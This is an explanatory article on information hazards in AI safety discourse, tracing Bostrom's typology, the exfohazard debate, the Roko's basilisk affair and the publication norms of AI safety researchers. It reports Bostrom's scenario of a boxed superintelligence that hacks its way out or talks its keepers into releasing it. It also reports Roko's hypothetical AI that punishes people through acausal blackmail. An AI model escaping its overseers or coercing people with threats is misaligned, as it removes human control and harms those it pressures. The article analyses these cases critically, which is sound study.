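# Memetic hazards and information hazards in AI safety discourse

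## Where the terms came from: fiction and Bostrom's typology, 1976 to 2011

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in a 2011 paper, with examples ranging from spoiled football matches to bomb designs. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious damage, applied the term to their own writing. Some of them fear that a published insight will help someone build a dangerous system sooner, and several research groups now restrict what they publish for that reason. Others have worried about ideas that might harm anyone who thinks about them, which led one web forum to ban a topic in 2010. More recently, researchers have asked whether AI models learn bad behaviour from texts about dangerous AI.

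The terms "basilisk", "cognitohazard" and "memetic hazard" developed alongside Bostrom's vocabulary. They spread mostly through science fiction and internet horror, where they refer to images or ideas that injure the minds of people who take them in. People came to use both sets of terms on the same forums, often in the same conversations, and confused them.

### Memes, basilisks and the SCP Foundation

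The word "memetic" comes from "meme", which the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for "a unit of cultural transmission" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Meme*). A tune, a recipe or a belief passes from person to person by copying, somewhat as a gene passes from parent to child, and whatever people copy readily becomes common. In *Whatever happened to memetics?*, Fog (2023) explains that a meme's fitness is its ability to spread, whether it benefits or harms the people who carry it. He gives the example of a Facebook post claiming that a March with five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays comes once in 823 years, and promising money to anyone who forwarded the message. Users shared it more than a million times in a week, though the claim is easy to disprove with a calendar. The idea of a memetic hazard requires only that what spreads can differ from what helps.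 Memetics fared badly as a science. Its early researchers built mathematical models that fitted no real data, and the *Journal of Memetics* closed in 2005.

Harmful memes appeared in fiction well before Dawkins coined the word. In Damon Knight's "Definition" (1953), which SF Encyclopedia lists as a forerunner, an alien creed is so logically compelling that anyone who hears it immediately converts and starts preaching it. The story that mattered most for later talk of dangerous ideas is David Langford's "BLIT", published in the British magazine *Interzone* in 1988. A terrorist called Robbo sprays a stencilled pattern, the Parrot, on walls in a mostly Asian neighbourhood. The pattern kills anyone who sees it clearly, so he wears goggles that break up his view of it. Four policemen die looking at the stencil when they arrest him, and their colleagues realise that they cannot prove murder, because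 nobody can examine the evidence and live. Robbo expects only a fine for graffiti. But he has seen fragments of the pattern many times through his goggles, and alone in his cell he dies because he cannot stop his mind from fitting them together.

Extracts from a secret report, interspersed through the story, offer theories of how the images work. One is that they act as programs the human brain cannot safely run. The report is classified "BASILISK", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and from there the word came to mean any image or idea that harms whoever takes it in. Unlike the reptile's victims, Robbo dies of a thought he has assembled himself from parts that were each harmless.

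The second fictional source is the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror project made up of thousands of short texts written as the files of a secret organisation that locks up supernatural objects. It grew from a 2007 post on the paranormal board of the website 4chan, according to *Secured, Contained, Protected* (Dande, 2021). The first wiki opened on 19 January 2008, according to Wikipedia's *SCP Foundation*. Its writers developed technical-sounding jargon for things that attack the mind. In the glossary on the SCP Wiki, a cognitohazard is an object that is dangerous to perceive through any of the senses. An infohazard takes effect whenever someone refers to or describes it, so people can pass it on just by talking. An older list, SCP Wiki's *Dr. Mackenzie's Glossary of Terms*, defines an infohazard more briefly as something dangerous to know about. Neither glossary has an entry for "memetic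 hazard". Both use the term in passing, as an example of information so harmful in itself that the Foundation deletes it from its records, and the older list compares memetic agents to a mental virus.

The SCP-001 entry shows the SCP wiki's debt to Langford. It carries a "Berryman-Langford memetic kill agent", an image supposed to kill any reader without clearance. Berryman is the AI researcher in "BLIT" whose work produced the lethal pictures. Other entries reverse the idea with "antimemes", ideas that by their nature keep people from spreading them. In 2008 the British writer qntm wrote SCP-055, the wiki's first antimeme according to The Daily Star's *What you can't remember will definitely hurt you*.

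The phrase "memetic hazard" is probably older than the SCP wiki. In *Warning Signs for Tomorrow*, Anders Sandberg designed mock hazard signs for future technologies, including antimatter, self-replicating devices and software that might rapidly make itself smarter. A black light bulb stands for "memetic hazards", meaning really bad ideas, and Sandberg remarks that only a fine line separates stopping such ideas from censorship. The copy on the Lifeboat Foundation's website is undated, but Third Bit's *And I Thought I Worried a Lot…* (2006) linked to the piece on 22 October 2006, and MetaFilter users discussed the signs six days later in *Caution, future ahead* (2006). Neither page mentions the light bulb, so Sandberg could have added it afterwards, though nothing suggests that he did. Whether the SCP writers took the phrase from him or coined it independently is undocumented. He uses it to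 mean a bad idea that catches on, which is closer to Dawkins's memes than to Langford's lethal patterns.

### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom also thanks Sandberg, among others, at the end of his paper. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or potential spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom's 2009 draft already had this definition and much of the classification, along with an epigraph from Ecclesiastes about knowledge increasing sorrow.

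The word "potential" means that a blueprint counts even while it is locked in a safe. The word "true" excludes ordinary misinformation, such as a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Bostrom thinks many of those harms are obvious and sets them aside. Fog's calendar post is therefore a memetic hazard in Sandberg's sense but not an information hazard. The distinction is not entirely clean, because a true statement can cause harm through a false belief. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who is committed to obeying a scripture but doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. Telling him about the passage would put him in danger, even though the information is true.

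Bostrom sorts hazards twice, first by how the information travels and then by the kind of harm it does. He distinguishes six modes of transfer:

- **Data hazard.** Specific data create the risk: the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough, without the details. A capable physicist who hears that a fission reaction could make a bomb can work out much of the rest.
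- **Attention hazard.** The information is already public, and the harm comes from pointing at it. If a country's defence debate dwells on viral attacks, an enemy learns that viruses are a promising place to look.
- **Template hazard.** People imitate an example, sometimes without noticing, as when someone absorbs the habits of a bad role model.
- **Signaling hazard.** An act of communication reveals something about the sender. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots themselves, and an important subject then goes unstudied.
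- **Evocation hazard.** The manner of telling does the harm. A vivid description can set off mental reactions that a dry account of the same event leaves alone.

Attention hazard is the most counterintuitive type, because the usual defence of publishing something is that "it's already on the internet". Bostrom answers that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, most of them ineffective. A well-informed list of the best ones saves a great deal of work, even if every item came from a public library. How much it saves depends on the adversary, and Bostrom offers no measurements.

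His second scheme has six groups of effects.

| Group | Some of its types | One of Bostrom's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Enemy, competitiveness, commitment, knowing too much | Spies obtain the plans of a new weapon, and its inventors later face it in battle |
| Risks to social organisation and markets | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling, recognition | Buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer low prices, and owners of good cars stop selling |
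| Risks of irrationality and error | Ideological, temptation, biasing, neuropsychological | A recovering alcoholic reads a vivid account of a fine wine |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Disappointment, spoiler, mindset, embarrassment | Bostrom's grandfather drops hints about a match that Bostrom's father means to watch later |
| Risks from information technology systems | System failure, system misuse, artificial intelligence | A government builds a database for good ends, and a worse government inherits it |
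| Risks from development | Development | Basic research in physics prepares the way for the atomic bomb |

Langford's basilisk has a modest real counterpart in the third group. Bostrom mentions Medusa and the evil eye under neuropsychological hazards, then photosensitive epilepsy, in which flickering light triggers seizures. When a cartoon with a strobe-lit explosion aired in Japan in 1997, between 5 and 10 percent of viewers had mild symptoms and ambulances took 685 children to hospital. Nobody reported lasting damage, and mass hysteria may explain some of the cases. Images can therefore hurt people who see them, but the effect depends on a known weakness in some brains and is much weaker than the Parrot's.

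Four of the types bear directly on later arguments about AI.

A **commitment hazard** is a risk that learning something will weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Blackmail is the clearest example. A blackmailer has no leverage until his target believes that he holds damaging material, so she is safe until she learns of the threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A blindfolded driver cannot swerve at the right moment, so an opponent who sees the blindfold and prefers losing to crashing will give way. Ignorance protects people in both cases by removing the option of giving in, though the blindfold works only if the other driver knows about it. Roko's basilisk, the idea behind the 2010 ban, is an argument about a threat of this general form.

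A **norm hazard** threatens a social norm that depends on what people expect of one another. Honest people prosper where corruption is low but lose out where it is high, and accurate news that everyone else cheats can tip a society from the first state into the second. True information can also mislead a crowd when people copy each other. In Bostrom's example, hundreds of fans driving to the Glastonbury festival reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a hunch with a two-thirds chance of being correct. The first two turn right. The third has a hunch for left, but because all three hunches are equally reliable, right is twice as likely to be correct, so he follows the first two, and so does every car behind him. If the first two hunches are both wrong, which has a one-in-nine chance of happening, everybody gets lost. In thick fog, where no driver could see the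 car ahead, about two thirds of the fans would arrive.

A **development hazard** arises when progress in a field creates new capabilities that lead to bad outcomes, regardless of who holds them. Bostrom separates it from enemy hazard, which depends on a particular rival growing stronger. His main example is the physicists who found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many had entered the profession for the joy of discovery. He calls their earlier innocence perhaps excusable, but thinks scientists today have less of an excuse because they know that history.

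An **artificial intelligence hazard** is a computer-related risk that comes mainly from a program's intelligence rather than from the machinery it controls at the start. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent program that could only exchange text with its keepers might hack its way out or talk them into releasing it, then use people or robots to act in the world. His table lists the type under information technology systems, but in the text he declines to count it there except in special cases, such as a computer virus that infects an AI. Otherwise AI risk fits into the typology as the risk from any dangerous technology does, chiefly as a development hazard. The dangerous information is then the research that leads to such a program, and it is held by researchers.

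The news that a fission bomb is possible shows how the two schemes combine. By mode of transfer, it is an idea hazard, because it conveys the general idea without a blueprint. A successful test is a greater hazard than a theoretical paper, because every other government learns from it that the effort is worthwhile. If the physics is already in the journals, a speech about its military promise is an attention hazard, while a leaked design would be a data hazard. By effect, the news is an enemy hazard to a country whose rival can now copy the weapon, and a development hazard to everyone, because the bomb can bring disaster whichever state builds it first.

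Bostrom argues that faster research may not help the leader in such a race. If secrets leak faster as the gap between two countries widens, so that neither can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead, faster research only brings both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. A country already far superior in conventional arms might then do better not to rush to build a fission bomb. The Manhattan Project scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, which Bostrom grants was a reasonable justification when they began. Richard Feynman, who worked on the project, later thought he had failed morally by not reconsidering once that fear had gone.

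Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. The benefits of information may be so large that people still produce too little of it even after allowing for every hazard, and ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. When a response does make sense, there are alternatives to a ban. People can put less effort into finding or spreading some kinds of information, choose a better format, or supply more information when the harm comes from knowing only part of the story. Clumsy suppression often backfires. Peter Wright's dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it, and an enemy who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is worth having. Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued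 that insiders guard secrets partly because access to them confers status, and that a country that is unilaterally open in peacetime ends up militarily stronger.

Bostrom doesn't choose between two possible policies. Universities could give up their unquestioning commitment to truth and ask which fields to support, leave alone or even impede, with outsiders taking part because scholars favour their own subjects. Or societies could admit that knowledge sometimes hurts and stay loyal to free inquiry anyway, because it has done so much good. He adds that perhaps the best argument for the second policy is itself based on an information hazard, which he calls a norm hazard. Habits of truth-telling are fragile, and convenient exceptions could wreck them. He never estimates how common or serious any of his hazards are, and calling something an information hazard in his sense doesn't settle whether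 anyone should keep quiet about it.

### Harm to the knower or harm to everyone

Bostrom's category of information hazards is broad enough to include both a pathogen's genome and the ending of a film. Many readers of LessWrong, a web forum devoted to rationality and AI risk, had first met "infohazard" in fiction and took it to mean knowledge that harms the person who has it. People in biosecurity used the word in Bostrom's broader sense, for example to describe laboratory methods too risky to publish. One contributor to the forum proposed keeping "infohazard" for the broader sense and using "cognitohazard" for the narrower one. The contributor had first preferred "memetic hazard", but a reader objected that this phrase should cover ideas, true or false, that do harm as they spread and mutate. Another reader replied that people already used the phrase for harm to the knower and that changing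 its meaning would confuse everyone.

The borrowing from SCP was also inexact. On the wiki, a cognitohazard is dangerous to perceive, while an infohazard is dangerous merely to know about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, argued in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* that "infohazard" should be reserved for information about which a person would say "Don't tell me that", such as the ending of a novel she is halfway through. He wanted a different word for information like a cheap recipe for nuclear weapons made from household materials, which would not harm the average person who learned it, and might even benefit them, but which society would much prefer nobody knew. He worried that "infohazard" had picked up mystical overtones from its use for information that harms the knower, and that these would colour its more mundane use for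 information that harms society. He considered "sociohazard", preferred a reader's pun, "outfohazard", and settled on **exfohazard**, meaning information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if it spreads to others who may act on it.

Some commenters objected that Bostrom's paper was the natural reference point and that the collective sense was more common and more important, so the rarer sense should get the new name. Others distrusted the whole vocabulary. A cult leader who hides his abuse has a motive to tell followers that the truth would hurt them, and a term that covers both "this would harm you" and "I want this kept quiet" makes that easier. This second objection is a strong one against Bostrom's definition, under which a murderer's phone records are an information hazard from the murderer's point of view. Yudkowsky's split partly answers it, because anyone who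 calls something an exfohazard admits that the listener is not the person who needs protection.

Neither proposal was fully adopted. The contributor who had suggested "cognitohazard" reported under Yudkowsky's post that it had not caught on, and had never heard anyone say "exfohazard" either, but allowed that usage in AI might differ. It does differ somewhat. A commenter under *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, a post on AI safety research, treats the word as shorthand for "information that should not be leaked". This definition adds a judgment that Yudkowsky's distinction lacks, because a fact can be dangerous in the wrong hands and still be worth publishing. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps closer to the original contrast, describing an exfohazard as a danger to a society and a direct infohazard as a danger to an individual. A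 spoiler tag or a content warning lets readers decide whether to look, which is enough when each reader risks only their own harm. It does not help with a weapon design, where the danger comes from the readers who choose to look.

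## Roko's basilisk and the ban on discussing it, 2010 to 2015

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a benevolent future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did too little to bring it about. A LessWrong user called Roko posted it in July 2010. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and kept the subject off the forum for more than five years. According to the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk*, a commenter on the original post noticed the likeness to the killing images in "BLIT", and another user first used the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. RationalWiki's editors are very critical of LessWrong.

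### Roko's argument

Roko built the argument largely from Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that relied on donors and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Roko was an intern at the institute. Yudkowsky hoped that someone would build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with the goal of doing roughly what humanity would want after careful reflection. He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

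On 22 July 2010 Roko wrote about donors whose partners threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contains the basilisk.

About 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence could save many of them, so each day of delay in building it means more deaths. The superintelligence therefore has a reason to want people in the past to have worked harder on its creation. It cannot send them a message, but it could adopt a policy of punishing anyone who knew about the risk of human extinction and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing it. A donor in 2010 who foresaw this policy would have a reason to give more.

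People who had ignored the problem would be safe. Roko suggested that the future might be pleasant for them and hellish for some donors, such as the less generous half. Anyone who gave more out of fear would be an even better target, because threats evidently worked on them. If the argument were sound, it would be what Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard, a risk that having some information makes a person a target. The donors might be long dead by the time the AI existed, so it would punish simulated copies of them. That would matter only to people who regarded a copy's pain as their own, as many LessWrong regulars did.

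Roko also proposed a way for donors to escape the threatened punishment. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket and firmly commits to giving away the winnings will therefore have paid in full in at least one branch. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

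Roko did not want anyone to obey the AI. He called the punishment "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian" and concluded that nobody should build an AI with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as its goal. A commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side and proposed a different goal that would rule out threats against people trying to reduce the risk.

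Later retellings often reverse Roko's point, which was that an AI that would punish ungenerous donors should never be built. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes the argument as a reason to give money and compares it to Pascal's wager, in which a person lives as though God exists for fear of losing heaven. The claim that the AI would punish ungenerous donors can equally support either conclusion. By 2015, nobody writing about the affair had given an example of someone using the argument to raise funds.

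### Two theories of choice

By the time the AI exists, the potential donors of 2010 have either given or not. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists in rational choice, an agent picks the action with the best effects. Punishing people now cannot cause them to have given more in the past, so it wastes resources. An AI that follows this theory never carries out the threat, and anyone who knows that can ignore the threat.

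Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory as a rival to causal decision theory, for cases in which two agents' choices are linked although neither causes the other. One such case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. An agent following causal decision theory defects, because defection pays more whatever the copy does. But the copy reasons identically and makes the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. An agent following timeless decision theory cooperates, because it chooses as if it were settling the result of a calculation everywhere that calculation runs, including inside the copy.

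Roko applied this across time. If a donor understands a future AI's program well enough to predict it accurately, she is in effect running part of it in her head. If she foresees that the AI would punish her for not donating, she donates, and if she foresees that it wouldn't, she keeps her money. Timeless decision theory therefore seemed to give the AI a reason to punish, even though its decision comes long after hers. This kind of supposed threat is called acausal blackmail. The agent cannot communicate with its target, so the threat works only because the target predicts what the agent would do. Stuart Armstrong had introduced the concept on LessWrong four months before Roko's post.

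### Why the threat fails

Most LessWrong users who replied to Roko rejected the argument, chiefly because the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threatened punishment. Timeless decision theory complicates that objection but doesn't remove it, because whether the threat works depends on how well the person being threatened can predict the AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI loses 1 unit by punishing one person, would gain 100 from that person's extra help, and punishes only people who did not help.

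| The person | Chance of helping an AI that really punishes | Chance of helping an AI that does not | AI's average result if it punishes | AI's average result if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to threats and can tell what the AI will do | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Ignores threats | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0 |
| Is frightened but cannot tell what the AI will do | 50% | 50% | 49.5 | 50 |

Punishing benefits the AI only in the top row, because in the bottom row it gets just as much help by leaving people frightened and never punishing anyone. More generally, let *p* be the chance that a person helps an AI that really punishes, and *q* the chance that they help one that does not. Punishing benefits the AI only if 100(*p* − *q*) is greater than 1 − *p*.

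The same formula shows how a defender might rescue the argument. If *p* is 50 percent, a gap of just over half a percentage point between *p* and *q* is enough, so Alice's guesses about Bob need only be slightly correlated with the truth. Yudkowsky replied in a 2014 Reddit thread that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. The AI would much prefer that people believed the threat without its having to carry it out, and they could not tell whether it was bluffing. This seems right, because a donor in 2010 was guessing about a machine that nobody had designed, and there is no evident reason why the guess should depend at all on what the machine eventually does.

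It is equally unclear which behavior would be punished, since some other AI might punish everyone who gave in to the first one. Philosophers make the same "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, arguing that a different god might punish people who worship out of calculation. Roko accepted in 2020 that the objection applied to the basilisk.

Refusing to give in is a simpler defence, because it requires no knowledge of the AI. Two commenters in *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion from 2014, pointed out gaps in this defence. One asked what happens if the AI, to make its threats more effective, has committed itself to punishing even when punishment achieves nothing. The other noted that a person who refuses shares the world with people who don't. In the illustration, nine people who give in and one who refuses are worth 899 to a punishing AI. If it had to treat everybody alike, it would therefore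 keep the policy, and the one who refused would suffer. Both objections depend on people being able to tell which AIs really punish.

Nobody has proved whether timeless decision theory gives in to blackmail. The same is true of its successor, updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment. Neither theory has a complete formal statement, which a proof would need. A policy of never giving in to blackmail seems best, because it leaves blackmailers no reason to start. But an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, and nobody has worked out precisely how to keep the benefits of the first ability without the dangers of the second.

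### Yudkowsky's response

In his first comment, Yudkowsky wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and went on partly in capitals. He told Roko not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive to follow through. He wrote that the obvious course was to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail, though he admitted that he could not yet prove this formally. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to punish anyone who had thought about them in sufficient detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough detail to do it, and was not sure that he did himself.

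Within four hours Yudkowsky had deleted the post and all the comments. In a notice reproduced in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he wrote that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false. Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He returned briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He still put the probability of harm to himself at about 1 in 500.

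Yudkowsky began discussing the basilisk on Reddit about two and a half years after the deletion, and he later gave a fuller account there. He wrote that yelling at Roko had been very foolish, and he has also called removing the post "a huge mistake". He said he had never believed the original scenario. He thought there was about zero probability that a Friendly AI (his term for an AI that reliably preserves human values) would torture people for not helping it, and he would have built a different AI if he had expected a particular design to do so. He was shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured for having it, had promptly posted it publicly online. He also feared that some unknown variant might work. He wrote that since being exposed to such an idea benefited nobody, "its probability of being true was irrelevant".

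Yudkowsky's tone is calmer in this account than in his 2010 comment, where he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do "extremely evil things". But he had already doubted in that comment whether anyone knew enough to be in danger, so he didn't invent those doubts later to save face.

His rule is logically sound, since an idea that can do no good and might do harm is not worth spreading, however small the chance of harm. But it is hard to know that an idea can do no good. Roko was criticising a goal that Yudkowsky himself had proposed for a superintelligence, and a real flaw in that goal would have been worth knowing about. The rule also discourages rebuttals, which are useful at least to people who are already frightened. Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why the basilisk fails, but reluctantly, because a reader might find a way to repair it, and he withheld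 other objections for the same reason.

The rule also concerns whether to post something, and Roko had already posted. An outburst in a public thread was a poor way to contain the argument if Yudkowsky thought a clever reader might repair it, and a ban of more than five years was out of proportion if he did not.

Roko's argument was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense either, because that term covers only true information. A false argument can frighten people badly, but explaining the mistake may undo the harm. A variant that worked would be an information hazard, but nobody has publicly produced one.

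### What the ban did

Moderators removed discussion of the basilisk from LessWrong until October 2015, when they lifted the ban and posted a page explaining the affair. For several years before that, RationalWiki was the main source on the subject. An anonymous editor had added a passage to its article on LessWrong a few months after the deletion, and took Yudkowsky's reaction as evidence that the forum's users believed Roko. The users could not correct this on LessWrong. The deleted threads were also full of counterarguments, as RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out, so the most worried readers lost the material most likely to reassure them.

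In July 2014 *Slate* published an article called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and that November the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in a strip about an AI in a box. Users in the thread *Todays xkcd* complained that a Google search led straight to RationalWiki and that the first page of results contained nothing from Yudkowsky. One guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had caused "probably a hundred more people" to hear of the idea, a number that must be far too low given the comic's readership. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI.

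A researcher who had shared a flat with Roko in Oxford, and whose unfinished work the post had garbled, was more sympathetic to Yudkowsky. He thought the idea probably had negative expected value for most people who read it. He still called the deletion a mistake, because more people had read and thought about the post than would have if Yudkowsky had left it alone.

Bostrom's warning that clumsy suppression backfires fits the case well. Yudkowsky deleted a discussion that people were already reading, after insulting its author in front of them. It is harder to know how far the warning generalises, because successful censorship goes unnoticed. One LessWrong user gave the example of a Reddit technology forum where a program removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone realised.

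The ban also provoked an ordinary threat, described in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Its author had promised to raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, by 0.0001 percent whenever a moderator censored a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky censored a post anyway, and by the author's estimate the risk had risen as promised twenty minutes later. There is no reason to think that any emails had that effect. But the author claimed to have punished someone for ignoring the threat and intended to keep doing so, which is what worried the commenter who asked about AIs that commit themselves in advance. The author denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a law, which also works by changing people's incentives. Anyone trying to prove that a decision theory resists blackmail would first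 have to distinguish blackmail from other ways of changing incentives.

### Who was frightened

Roko mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares about a scenario of this kind and wanted to remain anonymous. In his notice, Yudkowsky referred to "some readers". The RationalWiki article's author reported writing it after receiving emails from LessWrong readers who were obsessed with the basilisk, knew intellectually that it was silly and could not talk about it on LessWrong. The emails stopped once the article was up. None of the three said how many people were affected beyond the one Roko mentioned.

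The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey asked whether people had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Of 1,606 respondents, 142 (8.8 percent) had felt some anxiety, and another 189 (11.8 percent) had felt it but said that they worried about everything. The other 1,275 had felt none. At the time of the survey, 29 people were worried, as were another 60 who said that they worried about everything. Of 1,518 people who reported the longest time they had spent worrying, 93 answered a day or more, including 13 who answered a month or more. Seventy-five of 1,469 (5.1 percent) thought Roko's argument was correct, while 339 accepted it but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons.

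These figures come from people who chose to take part six years after the event, and they probably leave out anyone who had left the community in distress. Eight of the 75 believers also said they didn't know what the basilisk was, and a few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey. Only 331 people reported any anxiety, but 804 gave a length of time for their worrying, so many of them may have counted simply thinking about the basilisk as worrying. Lasting distress seems to have been rare in this group, but a few people reported it.

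Some critics suspected that MIRI profited from fear of the basilisk. Survey respondents who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely to have donated to MIRI. However, people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to worry about the basilisk and to donate, and the survey data cannot show whether fear of the basilisk itself led to donations.

*The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk and had written that she came to believe unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world.

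The anthropologist Beth Singler interprets the affair as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form outside any recognised religion. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), she considers how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and how people came to expect a superintelligence with purposes of its own. She finds this significant because these communities openly oppose religion and aim to perfect human rationality. Her reading suits the version that frightened people, in which an unseen judge knows who failed to help. It suits Roko's own post less well, because Roko wanted to stop people from building the superintelligence, while Pascal wanted people to live as though God existed.

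## Secrecy and publication norms among AI safety researchers, 2016 to 2026

The findings that AI safety researchers now withhold are what Yudkowsky called exfohazards, which are dangerous only if they spread. Researchers fear that a published result will help someone build a more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it, or help criminals and governments misuse existing systems. Roko's basilisk, by contrast, alarmed people because of what it might do to anyone who thought about it.

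Much of this worry concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both alignment research and capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful, require understanding how these systems learn. A researcher who works out why a system behaves badly may also learn how to train a better one. Often several people have the same finding, and any one of them can publish it.

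### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why decisions about publishing can go wrong even when everyone means well. They imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful acts to happen when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, because the most optimistic one decides.

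In their model, publishing has a true value that nobody knows. Each person estimates it with random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person publishes only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. If five people decide independently, the probability that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so the probability that at least one publishes is 0.58. With twenty people, it rises to 0.97. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish and the estimates are correct on average.

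The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of the five can veto a publication worth +1, the probability that someone wrongly does so is 0.58. Under the same assumptions, four ways of deciding compare as follows.

| Rule for a group of five | Chance that work worth −1 gets out | Chance that work worth +1 stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
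| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |

Voting works best, but it requires telling the voters about the finding, which may be the step in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a remedy that requires no communication, in which each person publishes only if their estimate of the work's value clears a higher bar. If the values of possible publications are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, that bar cuts the chance that work worth −1 gets published from 50 percent to 9 percent, while work worth +1 still gets published 94 percent of the time. In this example, a little extra caution holds back little good work, provided people know roughly how many others hold the same finding.

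Scientists have acted collectively before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the risks. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

The three philosophers raise a serious objection to their own argument, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the others with access would presumably have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. The philosophers answer, without data, that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse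 pushed them closer to the right level of boldness. The model also treats errors as independent, but researchers who read the same forums probably make many of the same mistakes. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a bad publication would fall back to 16 percent.

### Policies at MIRI, OpenAI and Conjecture

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, went furthest towards secrecy. In 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares explained the policy for the institute in *2018 Update* (2018). MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about alignment, and it could not tell in advance what else those concepts would make possible. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but speeds nothing up, and MIRI would want to spread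 those as widely as possible. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of the systems that can.

The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Soares reported that many of them flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where they knew their discussions would stay private. Under the new rule, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before publishing. The policy also spared them the time it took to write up half-formed ideas, which few outsiders found useful. Soares expected it to make recruiting, raising money and getting criticism from outsiders substantially harder.

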